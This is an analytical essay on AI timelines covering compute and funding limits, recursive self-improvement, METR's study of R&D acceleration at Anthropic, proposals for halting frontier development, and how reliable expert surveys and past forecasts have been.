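Chip supply is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, and the largest AI companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the supply keeps growing at its current rate, they will go from using a quarter of the total to using all of it in about two and a half years. After that they can grow only as fast as the supply, which lengthens the 9-year wait to about 14 years. They also need chips to serve their customers, whose demand appears to be growing much faster than capacity.

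The supply of computing power isn't about to stop growing. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the AI chips it shipped for Google. But the IEA expects the shortage of fast memory for these chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also argues that each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the time from starting a project to releasing a product. Investors facing an uncertain return will then prefer to expand in smaller steps and see how each product sells.

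Training data also has to grow, though more slowly than compute. Under the usual scaling laws, a millionfold increase in compute requires about a thousand times as much data. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, so a model trained with a million times its compute would need about 16 quadrillion. That is near the top of Epoch AI's estimated range for the training data available by 2030, which includes images, video and repeated use of the same text. The indexed web has only about 500 trillion words of unique text. Models can generate more data, but this works best on problems where a program can check the answer.

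Money may run out before any of these. The capital spending of the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Four more years of 75% growth would bring annual spending to $6.6 trillion, around 6% of the world's output. The companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own funds, so growth depends on what lenders and shareholders expect to earn. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that growth will probably continue until 2030, but lists a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

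A loss of investor confidence could stop growth within a year or two, sooner than any of the physical limits is likely to. The halt would probably be temporary. Investors lost a great deal of money on internet companies in 2000, but they were funding new ones within a few years.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay particular abilities. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. They also assume that A improves according to a standard equation from the economics of research:

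dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. So if all compute grows half as fast, algorithms also improve half as fast. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that horizons would grow half as fast too.

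To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, levelling off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They describe this evidence as limited.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI with a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require happens after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays are longer still, and AI that can complete week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

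Some of these dates are already too pessimistic. The best models reached week-long tasks in late 2026, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months they would reach month-long tasks by mid-2027, before the planned slowdown begins. Horizons have also grown faster since 2025 even though growth in chip sales had slowed, so they can't be strictly proportional to compute. New training methods probably explain much of the difference. The model is still a useful warning against extending METR's trend into the 2030s without considering where the compute will come from.

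### Better algorithms on the same computers

If algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year, the rate in the earlier estimate by Epoch AI and MIT, effective compute rises a millionfold in 13 years on the computers that exist today. This requires researchers to keep finding improvements without ever larger experiments. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. The "in step" column uses Whitfill and colleagues' equation with λ/β at 0.95, an estimate they cite for OpenAI.

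| Yearly growth in compute | Wait if algorithms stop improving | Wait if algorithms improve in step with compute | Wait if algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 9 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 15 years | 8 years | 7 years |
| 1.3-fold | 53 years | 27 years | 11 years |
| 3.5% | 400 years | 205 years | 13 years |

The last two columns differ little while compute grows quickly, but if compute grows only as fast as the economy, one gives 13 years and the other two centuries.

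The evidence that progress in algorithms depends on compute is fairly good. The advantage of transformers appears mainly in large models, and researchers have to train large models to discover such advantages. In a version of Whitfill and colleagues' model where the number of researchers also matters, halving the growth of compute still slowed the growth of horizons by about 45%.

However, all this evidence comes from years when compute was growing fast, and researchers had little reason to look for ideas that didn't need more of it. There is clearly room for such ideas, since Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much compute as a human brain uses during childhood. If LeCun or Deutsch is right that the field needs a different approach, a plateau in compute might delay superintelligence very little, because whoever found the approach could try it on the enormous data centres companies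 have already built. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case where AI does the research itself, and concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not hold it back.

I think the middle column is closer to the truth for people working with present methods, but 205 years is still too long. That estimate assumes that chips never improve and that nobody finds a more efficient way to experiment in all that time.

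### Fewer researchers, war and collapse

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones described a slower way for progress to stop: the world's population could shrink permanently, as it would if families everywhere had fewer than two children on average. In many growth models, knowledge then levels off while humanity gradually disappears.

The equation for algorithms gives the same result if E is the number of researchers instead of compute. Suppose algorithms now improve 2.8-fold a year, the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, and λ and β both equal 1. The total improvement can then never exceed

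1 + 1.03 / 0.005 = 207

where 1.03 is the natural logarithm of 2.8. Each new improvement is harder to find and there are fewer people to look for it, so algorithms would never get more than about 200 times better, however long people waited.

The argument that a falling population will slow AI research is a serious one about the distant future, but it has little bearing on this century. The United Nations doesn't expect the world's population to peak until the 2080s. Only a tiny share of people work on AI, so the number of AI researchers can grow for a long time while the population falls. OpenAI's staff has been growing 60% a year. If AI can do research, the number of human researchers matters even less.

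War could interrupt progress much sooner. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and the IEA notes that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones. Losing the Taiwanese factories would set the field back by years, but probably not by centuries, because the knowledge of how to build them would survive. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about a decade of 1945.

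A delay of centuries would require a collapse in which people lost the ability to make advanced chips. This risk mostly lengthens waits that were already long, because a longer wait leaves more time for a collapse. If the chance is 0.1% a year, it adds up to about 1% over the 9 years of the fast case and 33% over the 400 years of the slow one.

### A deliberate halt

People could also choose to stop. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because smaller-scale research continues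 and other companies haven't stopped.

On the same day, The Next Web reported, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, so in principle the limits could hold forever. But the companies don't agree on how to measure ability. OpenAI suggested measuring it by how well a model predicts text, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that this measure would be easy to game.

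In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international treaty to ban work towards superintelligence and supervise large collections of AI chips.

Such a treaty would be easier to enforce at first than many arms agreements. Few companies can make the chips, and a data centre that uses gigawatts is hard to hide. The IEA already tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite. But hiding one would get easier if research continued. Chips are becoming 1.28 times as efficient each year, and algorithms 2.8 times. At those rates, the power needed for a given result falls a thousandfold in five and a half years, so a run that takes 6 gigawatts today would take 6 megawatts, about as much as a factory. A halt meant to last a century would therefore also have to restrict research on chips and algorithms, which inspectors can't monitor by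 satellite.

To last a century, a treaty would also have to survive about 25 US presidential terms and any changes in Chinese policy. A treaty with a 2% chance of breaking down each year has a 13% chance of lasting 100 years. At 0.5% a year, the chance is 61%. The record of comparable agreements is mixed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people feared at the time, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built them outside it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

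Some agreements do last, such as the one the United States and Britain made in 1817 to limit warships on the Great Lakes, which is still in force. But neither side has had much to gain from breaking it. A ban on superintelligence would last like that only if governments came to believe that building it would be a disaster for the builder. If they thought instead that the first to build it would win a decisive advantage, each would have a strong reason to cheat, and even a twenty-year halt would be hard to achieve.

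## Whether AI research will speed itself up or be held back

Most of the long waits described so far assume that people do the research. If AI systems take over that work and do it ten times faster, two hundred years of progress would take 20 years. At a hundred times the pace, it would take two. Both camps therefore care about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further.

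The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine much cleverer than people could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. The difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them, or the research may need something that better machines don't supply.

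### When the loop sustains itself

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of its software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research input. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the return to research, r, the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. If r is above 1, efficiency more than doubles each time input doubles, so progress keeps accelerating without new chips or people. If r is below 1, progress slows.

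In a simple version of the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms (with β = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the waits are:

| Return to research, r | Each doubling compared with the last | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | 10 years |
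| 0.8 | 15% longer | 10 years | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 37 years | about 1,200 years |

If r is 0.5, software becomes 32 times as efficient in under six years, but a millionfold gain takes more than a thousand years, so fast early progress doesn't rule out a very long wait. The estimate of r for OpenAI, 0.95, is based on compute for experiments. If it also holds for AI labour, a millionfold gain takes about 14 years.

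In practice, doubling software efficiency doesn't double AI's contribution to research. Cunningham's group therefore multiplies r by measures of how much AI's abilities rise with software efficiency and how much research effort rises with those abilities. The loop sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1. By the group's rough calculation, that happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The group concludes that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but has been getting stronger.

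A loop too weak to set off an explosion can still speed up algorithmic progress. In the same model, a loop with a fraction s of the required strength eventually multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by 1/(1 − s), as long as staff and chips keep growing as before. At 9% a point, s is about 0.6 and the multiplier is 2.5, so AI could more than double the pace of progress. That progress would fade if staff and chips stopped growing.

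The loop can also start strongly and then stall, a pattern Cunningham's group calls a growth spurt. If a training run splits its compute equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them, the run cannot become more than twice as efficient. The group expects AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

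The compute needed for experiments is another possible bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' labour can replace compute. Its main estimate was that labour can replace compute easily, which would let AI research speed itself up on existing chips. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, a shortage of compute could still hold AI researchers back. The data were too limited to settle the question.

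### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI research has started to speed itself up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

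METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends on how METR analysed it:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
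| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

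METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up and its analysis of bottlenecks. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says its progress may soon double in speed.

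The public evidence also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, on which AI has advanced fastest anyway, so progress on messier work could be slower.

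### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double the pace of progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster they would need to be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

If better algorithms and more training compute contribute equally to progress, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (from 1 + 1 to 3 + 1). If researchers' labour and their compute for experiments also matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they have to work nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra's estimate at this stage is that researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, which she then raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

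A tenfold speed-up of this kind is worth much more than ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits her estimate. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

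The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted a similar calculation, with researchers working seven times as fast, but he explains why he changed his mind in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). If a team's output rises with the square root of its size, working seven times as fast raises output as much as having 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and Tadepalli doubts its researchers would agree.

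OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, this implies a speed-up of

1 / √0.6 ≈ 1.3

Tadepalli calculates that a gain of this size would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10–12%. He thinks faster growth in compute for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI does, because METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation. A company whose researchers became more productive would also want to give them more compute. In the model he uses, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. Multiplied by the 1.12 from AI labour, that gives about 1.4. That matches METR's estimate for all developers, perhaps by coincidence, but is well below 1.9.

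But the survey probably understates the total effect of AI. It compares the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, and OpenAI's researchers may gain less than Anthropic's. The Slack polls are even weaker evidence, since people tend to remember the jobs where AI saved them a week. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned a claimed fourfold gain, if that meant AI was as useful as having staff work four times as fast.

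OpenAI's other data also suggest a moderate effect. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it expects the overall pace of research to rise less than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that by November, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them.

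There is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up than that AI caused most of the speed-up. The cause matters in the long run because a speed-up that depends on extra chips will end when the supply of chips can't keep up.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project accepted METR's estimates. They assumed that progress was about twice as fast as before, attributed 80% of the speedup to AI, and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This was five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the rapid takeoff scenario that members of the group had published in 2025.

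This led to their 35–65% chance of AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and to their 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher. They define the latter as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They dated it in several ways:

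| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each point of ability adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
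| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data behind them comes from one company and some of it is employees' impressions. One error could therefore shift several dates at once. Most of the simple methods also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late.

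The earliest date also has the problem of relying on runs that were very unlikely under the group's model. Before METR's report, the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November 2026, and the forecasters kept only the runs that matched it. If the model is wrong, those runs may be a poor guide to 2027. The forecasters looked for the mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast dates moved later.

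Mowshowitz thinks people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's main objection would apply even if METR were right about everything. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, not whether AI that excels at such research would soon excel at everything else. Many people with long timelines think it wouldn't, because learning other work requires data that nobody can collect inside an AI company. If they are right, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and superintelligence much later.

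Cunningham's group models this case by separating narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy but don't contribute to this self-improvement. AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient but improve slowly at managing a hospital, for lack of suitable data. The TASTE test's results on research judgment suggest that even some abilities relevant to AI research may lag.

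Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects humans to remain a bottleneck in AI research. When Anthropic published a chart in September of how much of its research work AI could do, he replied that automating tasks isn't the same as speeding up progress, and cited programming as a precedent. Many teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential.

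He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. If every laboratory uses the same few models, their ideas may also become more alike. This is a reason to doubt forecasts based on lines of code or numbers of experiments, but a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which measures how good the resulting models are.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research can solve the remaining weaknesses. In a conversation with Ege Erdil that Patel (2026) published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he said that once AI does all the research, limitations such as the need for enormous amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly". Human brains show that much more efficient learning is possible. But nobody knows whether AI researchers could quickly find a way to achieve it, and METR's study provides no evidence either way.

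### Erdil's case for decades

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has made the most detailed case for a wait of decades. In 2025 he estimated that people who could do their jobs remotely earned about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when spending on AI might reach that level. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would get there in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annual revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter. At that rate, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

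The second calculation is one of the few ways to get "centuries" from a recent trend in AI, but Erdil considered it clearly too pessimistic, and AI spending has since grown much faster than a straight line. He chose a path between the two calculations, in which growth slows as the industry gets bigger. For example, the revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast.

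His second argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Evolution had a very long time to make people good at seeing, moving and coping with messy surroundings, but almost none to make them good at arithmetic. Erdil notes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but were less than ten times faster at the longer, open-ended tasks that AI agents did in 2025. He expected this speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work closer to what brains do well.

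If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, replacing workers also requires a vast number of chips. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He based his 2045 median for automating all remote work partly on this calculation.

He also doubted that AI could dramatically speed up its own development while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. He argued that a researcher's job is as messy as other office work, so AI shouldn't automate it much earlier, and that more thinking would soon add little without more experiments and real-world data. He expected the large acceleration to come later, after AI had automated much of the economy and the extra output could pay for more chips, factories and data.

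Erdil called his arguments against the faster route "not very strong", and his view has shifted. In 2025 he put the chance of a tenfold acceleration of this kind within ten years at roughly 10%. In November 2026 he put the chance of a software-only explosion over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is now 2040. He also expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

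### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform the world over decades, at the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing new methods from building useful products, and both from the much slower process by which organisations adopt the products and reorganise around them. Factories had electric motors for decades before their owners redesigned buildings and workflows to make full use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

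Slow adoption would delay superintelligence if AI has to learn from being used. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, can put a car on public roads only when it is safe enough, but they need to drive it there to discover rare dangers, so each stage takes years. If AI has to learn medicine, management and government in the same way, institutions will limit how fast it improves, whatever happens inside AI companies. If it doesn't, a system could greatly outperform people before many organisations use it.

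This argument is strongest for work where mistakes do serious damage and results come slowly. It doesn't apply to mathematics or most programming, where AI can practise as much as needed without anyone's permission. Companies may also get around the limits on practice by training AI on records of past work or in simulations.

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is broadly sympathetic to sceptics like Narayanan, but says their best arguments are about speed and scale. In his view, these arguments suggest that self-improvement will be slower than its advocates expect and superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, but they don't show that AI is developing in a different direction.

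### What a wait of centuries would need

None of these critics argues that superintelligence is centuries away. Erdil's median estimate is 14 years, Narayanan and Kapoor write about decades, and Tadepalli argues only that superintelligence is unlikely in 2027. Anyone who argues that their bottlenecks will delay superintelligence for centuries has to show that the bottlenecks cover most of the remaining work.

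If the remaining work would take W years at the old pace, AI can't speed up a share f of it, and AI does the rest m times as fast, the wait is

W × (f + (1 − f)/m)

With a tenfold speed-up, this gives:

| Share of the work AI can't speed up | 100 years of work left | 400 years of work left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 40 years |
| 10% | 19 years | 76 years |
| 50% | 55 years | 220 years |

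Even Hanson's upper figure of four centuries shrinks to 76 years if a tenth of the work stays at the old pace and the rest goes ten times faster. For the wait to stay above 200 years, nearly half the work would have to stay at the old pace. Narayanan's human bottleneck would therefore have to be very large, and stay large as people learned to reorganise research around AI.

A weak feedback loop could also produce a very long wait, as the row for r = 0.5 shows, but that calculation assumes that the stock of chips never grows. A weak loop would lead to a wait of centuries only if computing power also stopped growing for a long time, which would need its own explanation.

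The remaining possibility is that superintelligence requires experience that accumulates at the speed of the outside world. If AI needed ten rounds of practice, each depending on the last, at something whose results take 20 years to appear, it would need two centuries however fast it could think. But people become experts in medicine, business and politics within one career, and AI systems could gather experience in thousands of places at once and share it. For the wait to last centuries, AI would have to remain a much less efficient learner than a person, even after automated researchers had spent the equivalent of many human lifetimes trying to make it learn more efficiently.

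## What expert surveys and past forecasts are worth

In 2022, a large group of AI researchers estimated an even chance that machines could do every human job by 2164. That is about as close as the big surveys come to a median wait of centuries. A year later, a similar group gave 2116, while colleagues asked a nearly identical question gave 2047. Before relying on any of these dates, it helps to know how the researchers arrived at them and how well such groups have predicted AI so far.

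### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covers the second round, which ran from June to August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The organisers invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues widened the invitation to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. They randomly assigned some respondents the HLMI question and others the FAOL question.

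| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| HLMI, 90% chance | 2288 | 2186 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 |

The 90% dates come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of surveys going back to 1972 that the group has kept up to date.

The samples are fairly good. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people it contacted in 2023 took part, compared with 4% in a similar survey by another team. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid people to answer, so the replies didn't come only from those with strong views about AI's dangers. Some of the remaining bias makes the dates too late, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others but were less likely to reply.

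Even a representative sample of experts can be guessing. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for 32 specific tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys had moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 had moved later. If researchers had barely changed their minds about what AI would do next, it's hard to see what they had learned that brought the automation of all work half a century closer. ChatGPT may have made the distant future feel nearer. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts "rough estimates".

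### Tasks and occupations

Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, respondents put FAOL more than 60 years after HLMI. Hundreds of people answered each question, so chance differences between the groups can't explain the gap.

Grace's group doesn't know the cause but offers several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of what makes work difficult. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but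 not when they read "task", or estimated when machines would be adopted although they were asked when automation would be feasible.

Another choice of wording matters almost as much. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated how likely it would be in 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace's group gave them equal weight.

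Depending on the question, AI researchers in 2023 thought machines had an even chance of surpassing people at all work in 17, 34 or 93 years. The 2047 (HLMI) and 2116 (FAOL) dates come from different questions, and a larger group answered the one that gave 2047, so citing either date alone leaves out relevant evidence. People mostly cite the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date, of which six gave only 2047 and one gave both.

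He recommends treating the two questions as one and reporting a range. Combining the answers and averaging them differently gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a fairer summary than either median, though it doesn't remove the contradiction. If two random samples of the same group give dates 70 years apart for practically the same event, many people in that group may have no settled opinion.

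### The minority who expect centuries

The 90% dates for HLMI, 2288 and 2186, depend heavily on AI Impacts' choice to average everyone's probability for each year. They may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that researchers take a wait of centuries seriously.

Suppose 85 out of 100 researchers are certain that HLMI will arrive by 2100, and the other 15 are certain that it won't arrive before 2500. The average probability is 85% in 2100 and stays there for four centuries, so the group's 90% date is 2500 or later, even though 85 of its members rule out so late an arrival. The median researcher's probability is already 100% in 2100. Both are valid summaries, but only the average takes the minority into account.

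Adamczewski found that many respondents gave a probability near zero that full automation of labor (FAOL) would happen by 2080 or by 2100, while many others gave a probability near one. With the original method, FAOL does not become 80% likely until 2843.

In the raw answers from respondents asked how many years away FAOL was, the median for a 50% chance was 70 years, but at least 15% said 200 years or more. For a 90% chance, at least 15% said 500 years or more. In 2023, then, too many AI researchers expected FAOL to take centuries for the view to be dismissed as one roboticist's opinion.

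That minority is smaller when the question is worded differently, though. When asked the equivalent question about HLMI, at least 85% of respondents gave it at least even odds of arriving within 50 years. The 90% dates are also earlier in other surveys than in those by AI Impacts. In four samples of AI and robotics researchers from 2017 to 2019, they fell between 2109 and 2119. A job that machines can't do for 200 years might also be a manual one, in which case superintelligence could still come much sooner.

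### Forecasts that were too slow

Most of these dates are decades away, so nobody can check them yet. But the same kinds of people have made predictions about nearer events.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events, mostly in world politics). One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. An AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One unlikely event doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, but it does favour the experts' forecast by a factor of 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3).

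Researchers also underestimated how soon AI would solve a major open math problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The 2023 survey had given about 2050, so the date moved later despite another year of progress. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026, less than two years after the December 2024 survey.

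The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes its monthly forecasts by 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4 percentage points a year. The panel therefore thought the event likely but did not expect it so soon, and it did much better than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

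Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is a member of this panel and has long argued that AGI might come by 2030. In October 2026 he compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
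| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, but higher than most of the panel's. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less.

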